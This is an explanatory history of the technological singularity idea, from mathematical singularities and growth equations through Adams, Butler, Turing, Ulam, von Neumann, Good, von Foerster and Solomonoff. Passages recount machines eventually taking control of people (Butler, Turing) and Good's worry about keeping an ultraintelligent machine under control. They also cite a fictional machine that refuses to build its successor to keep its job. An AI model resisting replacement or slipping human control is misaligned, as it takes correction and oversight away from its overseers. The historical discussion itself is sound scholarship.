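# The technological singularity: how its meaning changed from Ulam in 1958 to Kurzweil in 2005 and Sandberg in 2013

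## Singularities in mathematics and physics, and two older ideas about machines and progress

"The technological singularity" is a name for several different claims that technology will bring about a break in human history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a "singularity". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, named smarter-than-human minds as the cause. The inventor Ray Kurzweil redefined the word in 2005 as a period of irreversible change, and dated it to 2045. By 2010 the word had so many meanings that Anders Sandberg's conference paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* listed nine of them; he published the list again in a book chapter in 2013. The word came from mathematics and physics, where it already had more than one meaning, and this is the source of some of the later confusion.

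### Three technical meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The usual first example is 1/x at x = 0, where the function has no value because division by zero is undefined. As x approaches 0 from the right, 1/x grows without limit. It is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole. The growth near it is predictable, since the distance between x and 0 determines the size of 1/x.

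A function can also have a singularity where its value is finite. The function |x|, the distance of a number from zero, equals 0 at x = 0, but its graph has a sharp corner there and so no definite slope. Vinge (2005) used this wider sense when he explained his choice of word in the notes for a talk. He described a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

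An essential singularity is worse than a pole, because the function has no limit there, finite or infinite. The standard example is exp(1/z) at z = 0, where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to a power, and z may be a complex number, a point on a plane rather than on a line. As z approaches 0 from the right, the value grows without bound, and at z = 0.1 it is already about 22,000. As z approaches from the left, the textbook page *Discontinuous Functions* shows that the value falls towards zero. If z approaches from straight above or below, the value keeps the size 1 and moves around a circle, faster the closer z gets. Émile Picard proved that within any distance of 0, however small, this function takes every complex value except zero infinitely many times. Ulam's phrase in 1958 was "essential singularity", and a reader who takes it technically will picture this behaviour, which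 is very different from a curve that rises to infinity.

In physics, a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). No definition satisfies everyone, but the most widely accepted criterion is the existence of a path that stops, so that a particle or observer following it would "run out of world" after a finite time. Often some measure of curvature, loosely the strength of gravity, grows without bound along the path.

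A black hole's event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. In the standard picture, the horizon surrounds a central singularity at a distance, though physicists also discuss "naked" singularities, which would have no horizon. The horizon limits what people outside can find out, but spacetime breaks down only at the singularity, and does so whether or not anyone is looking.

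Writers on technology have freely mixed the two. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) holds that the term seems to come from black holes rather than from mathematics. He then compares the break in history to an event horizon: people before it cannot foresee what follows, just as nobody can see into a black hole from outside. This comparison describes a limit on what people can know, which is a feature of the horizon rather than the singularity. His account of the origin is also doubtful. "Essential singularity" is a mathematical term, and in 2005 Vinge listed the mathematical analogy before the physical one, which he described as a place where "the rules profoundly change".

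### Growth with and without an end date

Many arguments about the singularity depend on the difference between fast growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite time.

Suppose a quantity x, such as an index of technology, starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year, so that x′ = 0.02x, where x′ is the rate at which x changes per year. This growth is exponential, which means the percentage rate is constant. The doubling time is also constant, here 34.7 years. After 50 years x is 2.72, and there is no year in which it is infinite. The point where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upward depends on the chart's vertical scale, and extending the scale to larger values moves that point to the right.

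Suppose instead that growth depends on the square of x, so that x′ = 0.02x². At the start x still grows at 2% a year, because 1 squared is 1. But when x reaches 2 it is growing at 4% a year, and when it reaches 4, at 8%. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years, and the formula gives an infinite value at year 50. This is hyperbolic growth, and year 50 is its finite-time singularity. The exact solution is x = 50/(50 − t), with t in years, which has the shape of the earlier 1/x, flipped and moved to year 50.

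| Year | Exponential, x′ = 0.02x | Hyperbolic, x′ = 0.02x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

Both cases belong to one family, x′ = g·x^φ, which Sandberg discusses as a model of how knowledge grows. The constant g sets the pace, and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly what already exists feeds further growth. Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. If φ is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and x keeps growing forever but at a falling percentage rate. If φ is above 1, the doublings shorten by a fixed factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, which is 1/((φ − 1)g) when x starts at 1.

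Any φ above 1 produces a singularity, and a smaller φ only delays it. With g = 0.02 and φ = 1.1, x still reaches infinity, but after 500 years instead of 50. The first doubling takes 33.5 years, against 34.7 for the plain exponential, and after a century x is 9.3 instead of 7.4. Historical data are noisy and get worse the further back they go, so it would be hard to use them to tell this curve from the exponential, which has no singularity.

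A shrinking doubling time also does not guarantee that growth becomes infinite at a finite date. In one case Sandberg reports, x′ = (1 + log x)·x, the doublings keep getting shorter, but x is still finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, x becomes infinite at a finite date. Progress that is "faster than exponential" therefore may or may not have such a date.

Hardly anyone believes that knowledge will become infinite in a particular year, even if a formula gives that result. Some economists have rejected models with φ above 1 because they produce this infinity, and have concluded that only the exponential case is plausible. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, since a growth model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. On this reading, a finite-time singularity is a rough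 date by which something left out of the formula must take over. That seems a fair defence, but it means the formula can't be used to predict what comes afterwards.

### Henry Adams and accelerating progress

The idea that progress keeps speeding up is older than this use of the word. Henry Adams, an American historian and great-grandson of President John Adams, tried to measure it in *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, a chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. (The year in the title is the year of his life that the chapter covers. According to the editor's preface in the Project Gutenberg (1906) text, Adams wrote the book in 1905 and had a hundred copies privately printed the next year.)

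He used coal as his measure, and reckoned that the power the world got from it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for every ten years going back gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no figures for earlier centuries, and more or less admitted it. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling period of fifty years, or twenty-five, because "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted".

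Doubling every ten years is exponential growth, which has no end date. Adams still expected a break because he doubted that minds could keep up. He wrote that in 1900 an average mind could no longer understand the problems of science. He predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities unimaginable to anyone earlier. Another generation at this pace, he thought, would require a new kind of social mind. He added that the human mind had always managed to react and that nothing proved it would now fail, "but it would need to jump".

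Adams went further in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He proposed that human thought passes through phases, as ice changes to water and water to steam, and that it enters a new phase when its acceleration reaches a critical point. He supposed that each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts the square root of its length in years. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years is therefore followed by a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years, ending in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would then last about four years and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year ...". If the Mechanical Phase had lasted a century longer, the last phase would end in about 2025.

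The result depends on the unit of time. Counted in months, 300 years is 3,600, whose square root is 60 months, or five years, and the whole series ends in 1905. Continuing the rule past the point where Adams stopped doesn't lead to a finite-time singularity, because repeated square roots approach 1. Later phases would each last a little over a year, without end. Adams called the procedure an experiment and left the real values to physicists. He was also undecided about what would follow, which he thought might be an indefinitely long standstill or a transformation as surprising as that of a worm into a butterfly.

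*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) rightly counts Henry Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity, but it combines two of his separate calculations. It says he expected technology to be advancing along "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams used that phrase for the speed of thought in the twentieth century as a whole, which he calculated by squaring the value of 1,296 he had given the Mechanical Phase. The year 2025 comes from his calculation of how long the phases last, in which his first date was 1921 and 2025 was the fallback.

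### Butler and Turing on machines that overtake people

In Adams's scheme people acquire the new powers or fail to, and there are no thinking machines. The idea that machines might surpass their makers has a separate history. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist.

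Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had been published less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory to engineering. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than animals and plants had evolved, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he wrote that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. He expected that people would eventually become the machines' domestic animals and would, on the whole, be treated kindly, as horses and dogs are by their owners.

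Butler acknowledged the objection that machines depend on people to feed, mend and above all reproduce them. He answered that machinery already helped to make machinery, and that people had every interest in extending this. He called the outcome "simply a question of time", but gave no date or rate of growth, and closed by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. It is hard to say how much of this he meant, but he returned to the ideas in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to a later newspaper article in the Papers Past archive.

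Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. Turing, whose work in the 1930s had helped to found computer science, argued that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel. Turing was cautious about when this would happen. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his view that the prospect was remote but "not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all. Turing's machines improve through experience and conversation. The idea that machines would design better machines came from I. J. Good in 1965.

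### Four questions for every version

Adams wrote about a curve of accelerating progress, and Butler and Turing wrote about thinking machines, but none of them combined the two ideas. Later writers did so under the word "singularity", giving each idea different weight and often not noticing which one their argument depended on. Eden found that accounts of the singularity disagree even on basic points. Most of the differences show up in how the accounts answer four questions.

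1. What causes the change? It might be technology in general, as with Adams's coal and electricity, or specifically machines that outthink people, or people whose own minds technology has enhanced.
2. Is it an event or a period? Vinge in 2005 allowed for both a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours and a "soft takeoff" lasting years, whose beginning and end people might still be arguing about.
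3. What exactly breaks down? A growth formula can break down, and so can human supremacy, or the ability of people today to predict what comes next. Only the first of these resembles 1/x at zero. The last is closer to an event horizon.
4. When? Butler declined to say, Turing allowed a thousand years, and Adams offered 1921, with 2025 in reserve.

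## Ulam's 1958 sentence about a conversation with von Neumann

The earliest known text to apply the word "singularity" to technology and history is Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to create game theory and electronic computing, had died on 8 February 1957, aged 53. The obituary is 49 pages long and mentions the singularity in one sentence, at the bottom of page 5.

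In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race beyond which human affairs ...".

### The sentence in its paragraph

The paragraph begins with mathematics. Von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards, and he once told Ulam he feared that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. People's interests could change, he said, and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam then immediately turns to the conversation about technology.

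Ulam doesn't explain the connection, but the order suggests one. A mathematician who wonders whether anyone will go on caring about mathematics is already thinking about an end to human affairs as he knows them. In this context, a change in what people value would count as much as a change in what their machines can do. Nearly all readers meet the sentence on its own, so they can't see this.

The sentence also lacks most of the ideas that later writers have attributed to it. Ulam gives no date and doesn't explain why progress accelerates or why acceleration should bring human affairs to a break. He doesn't mention thinking machines either, although von Neumann had ideas relevant to them. Three pages later, Ulam describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but doesn't link them to the singularity.

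Ulam also doesn't say that growth is exponential, though Kurzweil read that into the remark in 2005. "Ever accelerating" means only that the rate of progress keeps rising. In the earlier family x′ = g·x^φ, with g = 0.02 and φ = ½, x grows from 1 to 4 in a century and to 9 in two. Progress accelerates because each year adds more than the year before, but the percentage growth rate falls from 2% to 1% over the first century. Exponential and hyperbolic curves fit Ulam's words equally well, and of the three only the hyperbolic curve has a finite-time singularity.

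Ulam wrote that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, which is weaker than a forecast that it will reach one. He also wrote that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. They might continue in some other form, so the sentence is not a prediction of extinction.

### Whose words they were

Ulam is the only known witness to the conversation. He did not record when it took place or who brought up the phrase. A few lines earlier he puts von Neumann's remark about the interests of humanity in quotation marks, but he uses none for the conversation. The surviving account is therefore Ulam's own summary, written after von Neumann's death.

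Either man could have chosen the phrase "essential singularity". Ulam recalls on the next page that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society in a mathematician's terms, which suggests the phrase was von Neumann's. But Ulam also wrote that way. In the same obituary, he describes von Neumann's walk as small steps with "considerable random acceleration".

An earlier draft survives in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Ulam sent the draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director, on 30 December 1957, explaining that he had written it in haste and asking what to add or omit. Oppenheimer answered on 9 January that he would not change a word. Ulam still changed several words and added an anecdote about Civil War battlefields, but the singularity sentence is identical in the draft and in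 print, so it was not a late addition or an editor's improvement. The draft doesn't show whether Ulam was remembering a phrase or composing one.

Later writers have usually credited von Neumann with the word. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, correctly introduced the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase, but then added that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More was more careful, saying that von Neumann "appears" to have used the term in the 1950s, without implying superhuman intelligence. Either may be right about the word, but the text only supports attributing it to Ulam, reporting a conversation with von Neumann.

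### Did two mathematicians mean the technical term?

Both men certainly knew what an essential singularity is in complex analysis, but nothing else in Ulam's sentence suggests the erratic behaviour that the technical term implies.

A better clue comes a page later, where Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". History was von Neumann's main interest outside science, and he knew it in extraordinary detail. In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its original formula works. For example, the series 1 + x + x² + x³ + … has a finite sum only when x lies between −1 and 1. Within that range the sum equals 1/(1 − x), which also has values outside the range, such as −½ at x = 3. For well-behaved functions of this kind, a short known stretch determines the extension along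 any given path. The metaphor is flattering to a forecaster, since it suggests that he knows one stretch of history well enough to extend it into the future.

A singularity is a point where such an extension breaks down, as 1/(1 − x) does at x = 1. If the two remarks are connected, the "essential singularity" could mean the point past which von Neumann's own way of forecasting would stop working.

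This is an interpretation, since Ulam does not make the connection himself. It also has a mathematical problem, because in the complex plane one can go around an isolated singularity, even an essential one, and continue beyond it. That is how the continuation gets from the original range to x = 3. The technical term therefore doesn't imply a barrier unless one adds that history runs along a single line of time and cannot go around the singularity. Ulam also wrote that human *affairs* could not continue, which is different from saying that forecasts could not. It seems most likely that one of the two men used a familiar term loosely.

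Ulam called most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, "amazingly correct". But he considered von Neumann wrong to think, after the war, that another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps under the influence of game theory.

### Von Neumann's own account in 1955

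The best evidence of what von Neumann thought about accelerating technology is his own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, which *Fortune* published in 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The essay does not use the word "singularity", but it describes a crisis and, unlike Ulam's sentence, gives a mechanism for it.

Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control of processes and faster communications, each of which made the others more effective. Because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time. Businesses, armies and states spread over wider areas, and this expansion had absorbed the tensions that technology created. It could not go on for ever, because the Earth has a fixed size, and he thought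 the limit was close or already reached.

Von Neumann's clearest example was war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military setback. With nuclear weapons, he wrote, existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and said nobody could tell how or when it would end.

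This argument does not depend on whether the growth curve goes to infinity, because anything that keeps growing by a fair amount each year will outgrow a planet.

Von Neumann was thinking mainly of nuclear power, automation and climate control. He thought energy might be free within a few decades. He also thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that people could warm it deliberately by spreading a thin layer of dark material over the ice fields. Since measures in the Arctic could alter the weather far to the south, he expected climate control to connect nations' affairs more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had.

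Computers play a small part in the essay. Von Neumann described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and expected them to take on industrial control and economic planning, but he didn't suggest that they would outthink people. In "Defense in Atomic War", a short piece from the same period, he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which makes a thousandfold increase in ten years. He discussed what this growth meant for ballistics, but drew no conclusion from it about machine minds in either piece.

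Much of the essay is about what to do. Von Neumann dismissed the banning of particular dangerous technologies as a "pseudosolution", for several reasons:

- The sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would work.
- Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Governments that tried to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years at a time.
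- A ban would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems.
- Prohibition goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He thought this the most important reason, and could imagine people accepting such restraint only after the disasters they feared had already happened.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Can We Survive Technology? by John von Neumann* objects that von Neumann seems to regard "differential technological development" as doomed. The phrase means steering progress by speeding up some technologies relative to others. Von Neumann's reasons are strongest against a permanent ban. He conceded that even a few years gained through military secrecy may be important, and someone who wants only to delay a weapon until a defence is ready could cite that in support.

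Von Neumann preferred to abolish war, but doubted that the revulsion against war in 1945 would last, since the revulsion of 1918 had not. The alternative he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", together with new political forms that nobody could design in advance, because most first guesses about the social effects of technology turn out wrong. He asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. His most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed able to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble".

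If the conversation Ulam remembered was on the same subject as the essay, then the human affairs that "could not continue" were probably those of separate nation states that settle their quarrels by war. This reading fits well, because in both texts progress accelerates until an existing way of life becomes unworkable. But Ulam does not mention the essay when he describes the conversation, and the paragraph around his sentence is about science and values, not weapons.

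### How later writers changed the remark

The most common mistake about the conversation is to date it to 1958, when von Neumann was already dead. EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* says he used the term in that year, and Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* places the conversation then. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Robert Smith notes the same error in a *Forbes* list of quotations and points out that the words are Ulam's paraphrase. Others put the idea earlier, also without basis, since Ulam gives no date for the conversation. In a 2008 interview with Vinge, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) after Vinge's death, the interviewer says that von Neumann and Ulam developed the concept in the 1940s.

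Some writers also shorten the sentence. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, replaces the words about "changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis and attributes the rest to von Neumann. Computerwoche makes the same cut. The shortened version leaves technology as the only thing that is changing. Ulam also named changes in the way people live, and that part connects the sentence to the worry about human interests just before it.

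In an online discussion in June 2002, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil told the audience that von Neumann had expected technology to reach a point of "almost infinite power". This paraphrase added to Ulam's sentence, which does not mention power. The sentence's only hint of infinity is the word "singularity", which does not have to imply infinity.

The most successful alteration is an added quotation that defines the singularity as the moment beyond which technological progress will become "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". It is not in Ulam's sentence or in the 1955 essay. The oldest known page with this wording is Danaylov's list, where he calls it von Neumann's "alleged" definition and gives no source. He posted the list in April 2012 but revised it as late as July 2024, so he may have added the quotation later.

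The wording probably comes from Vinge. In notes for a talk in September 2005, he mentioned the notion that progress "may become incomprehensibly complex and rapid", and referred readers to Ulam's obituary. This was his own summary, without quotation marks, and it was how he usually described the idea. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he said von Neumann had meant that progress would make the situation "unknowable". In the 2008 interview he spoke of progress too fast for people to understand. Somebody could easily have reversed the two adjectives and mistaken the summary for a quotation. No known page documents this step, so the explanation rests on the similar wording and the dates.

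Later sources left out the doubt about the line. *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2025), published on Danaylov's website, presents it as von Neumann's "own working definition". IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* credits von Neumann with nearly the same words.

The change affects the meaning. Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue as before, which is a claim about what will happen. "Incomprehensibly" makes it a claim about what people will be able to understand. These claims differ because people might understand a transformation and still be unable to stop it. Global Advisors (2026), a consultancy's website, for example, sensibly warns in its article on von Neumann that his "essential singularity" need not mean that any quantity becomes infinite. But it then quotes the spurious line as his later description and bases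 its interpretation on "the emphasis on incomprehensibility".

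## Intelligence explosion and growth to infinity, 1960–1985

In his sentence, Ulam gave no reason why progress should end in a singularity and no equation describing how it would. Over the next quarter of a century, other writers suggested a reason, which was that machines might design better machines. Equations came first from a study of world population and later from a forecast about artificial intelligence. None of these writers called the outcome a technological singularity.

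### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put his argument into a single paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
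3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Given the definition, step 3 is fairly safe. If people can design the first such machine, then a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity should be a better designer than they are. This step doesn't show that anyone can build the first one.

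Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture, had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which does not require anything to become infinite. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, reads the 1965 passage as anticipating a "strong singularity", in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. Good claimed less than that. He offered no growth formula, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and according to Gizmodo he never used the word "singularity".

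The proviso about docility applies only to step 5. The explosion would still happen if the machines were not docile, but people could not safely leave the inventing to them. The safeguard is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. In 1959 Good had written that the result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. By 1965 he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though he still allowed that it might make the human race redundant. He put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

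Later writers often drop the proviso. Sandberg and Kendiukhov both end the quotation just before it, whereas Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

Good considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Three years earlier his guess had been 1978. Both dates passed without one. His description of the machine has aged better: a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment and fluent in ordinary language. (He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons.)

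### The premise Good left out

Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three. A machine that can design a better machine guarantees one improvement and may lead to a long series of them, but an explosion requires the improvements to continue. Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that each gain in ability makes the next gain at least as easy.

Suppose, for example, that each machine takes a year to design its successor. The first successor is 10% more able than its designer, the next is 5% more able, the next 2.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on the one before, and the series never ends, but the total improvement is only about 21%.

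If each successor is 10% more able than the last and still takes a year to design, ability doubles about every seven years, which is exponential growth. But if each successor also works 10% faster than the last, the second design takes 0.91 years and the third 0.83, and at that rate infinitely many designs fit into 11 years.

All of these cases are consistent with steps 1 to 3, so "unquestionably" was too strong. Kendiukhov writes the premise as a formula in which the growth of machine intelligence depends on a power of the intelligence already reached. By the φ rule, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date only if that exponent is above 1. If the premise fails, machines might still be far more intelligent than people, as even the first one is by Good's definition, but their intelligence would not grow explosively from there.

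Good did address how hard the gains would be. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He had made a similar argument in 1962, when he suggested that the hard part was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equivalent to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than one equivalent to an ordinary baby.

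These are guesses about the distance from an ordinary mind to a brilliant one. Even if they are right, improving a machine already more intelligent than Newton might be much harder. Good considered a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, and the possibility that brains above a certain size become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large to organise. He bet against the ceiling but gave little reason. If it existed, he thought, an explosion would depend on specially bred men and women, who might find a way to remove the ceiling.

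The philosopher David Chalmers later listed diminishing returns, limits on intelligence and disinclination to continue among the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis and considers disinclination the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one. Good knew of a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

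### A population formula that reaches infinity

On 4 November 1960, the journal *Science* published a formula for human population growth that had an end date. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote the paper with two colleagues. Its full title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, gives the date (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960).

Von Foerster and his colleagues began with the usual theory of animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so the growth rate per head falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. They argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, and the growth rate per head would rise with numbers.

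To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and looked for the curve that fitted best. It was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left until 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. As τ falls to zero, N goes to infinity. The exponent is so close to 1 that halving the time left roughly doubles the population. In the notation used earlier, φ is about 2.

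The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The authors also calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They called the infinity an "interesting singularity", in the mathematical sense.

It's hard to tell how seriously they meant all this. For fun, they ran the formula backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They also joked that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". But they were serious about their proposal to stabilise the population by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The famous Friday also had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

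The date has now passed. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) uses United Nations projections to put the population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, while the formula gives more than 470 billion for the same day. Even if the population were to reach infinity in 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, it would have needed to be growing by about 18% a year in November 2026, but it was growing by 0.83%.

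### Why the fit failed

The formula's growth rate is 0.99/τ, which rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). By the early 2000s it had fallen to about 1.2%, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), which uses UN data.

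Sources give different dates for when the formula stopped working. Sandberg says that population has not fitted the curve since 1970. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. These accounts are mostly compatible. After 1960 the population at first grew faster than the formula required and built up a lead. The growth rate then stopped rising, but the curve did not catch up until the 1990s, so the formula kept giving good forecasts for decades after growth had stopped following its pattern.

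The Hungarian news site Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) gives the usual demographic explanation for why population growth slowed. The population had grown because better medicine, hygiene and food kept more children alive, not because people had more of them. Once fewer children died, families chose to have fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

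Both Origo and UA.News describe the 1960 forecast as exponential, but an exponential curve would have had no doomsday.

The formula also has a technological interpretation, which the economist Michael Kremer worked out in 1993 and Sandberg summarises. Kremer assumed that more people produce more inventions, that each invention builds on earlier ones, and that population always rises to the number that existing technology can support. Population growth is then proportional to the square of population, and both population and technology reach infinity at a finite date. On this view, the feedback between population and technology broke down when people stopped using extra output to raise more children. Francis Heylighen, a theorist of complex systems, argues that the general model can still hold, because parents now invest more in each child and better-educated people contribute more to technology.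 He may be right, but the model would no longer produce the simple curve that had fitted so well.

### Solomonoff's machine researchers

Machines could restore the feedback loop, since more money can buy more machines. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, modeled this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He described a series of milestones, including a general theory of problem solving, a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and one with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science. He then asked what would happen once such machines joined the people who design computers.

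In his model, C is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and it equals 1 when time starts. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. There are two equations:

C′ = R·x

(ln x)′ = A·C

In the first, the community grows each year by the computing power bought with that year's money. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone double x every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Twice as many researchers would double x every two years.

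The second equation can also be written x′ = A·C·x. Dividing this by the first cancels x and leaves dx/dC = A·C/R. As C grows from 1, R·x therefore rises from R by A(C² − 1)/2. But R·x is the growth rate of the community, so

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

The square of C eventually makes the growth hyperbolic, so C reaches infinity at a finite date for any R above zero. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy a machine community as large as the human one. If R is 0.1, that would take ten years.

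| R | Years to infinity, by direct integration | Solomonoff's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

Sandberg repeats Solomonoff's figures, which are all about a tenth of a year too high, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The size of the budget matters surprisingly little. When R is small, spending a tenth as much delays the infinity by only about 13 years, because ordinary progress makes computers ten times cheaper in that time.

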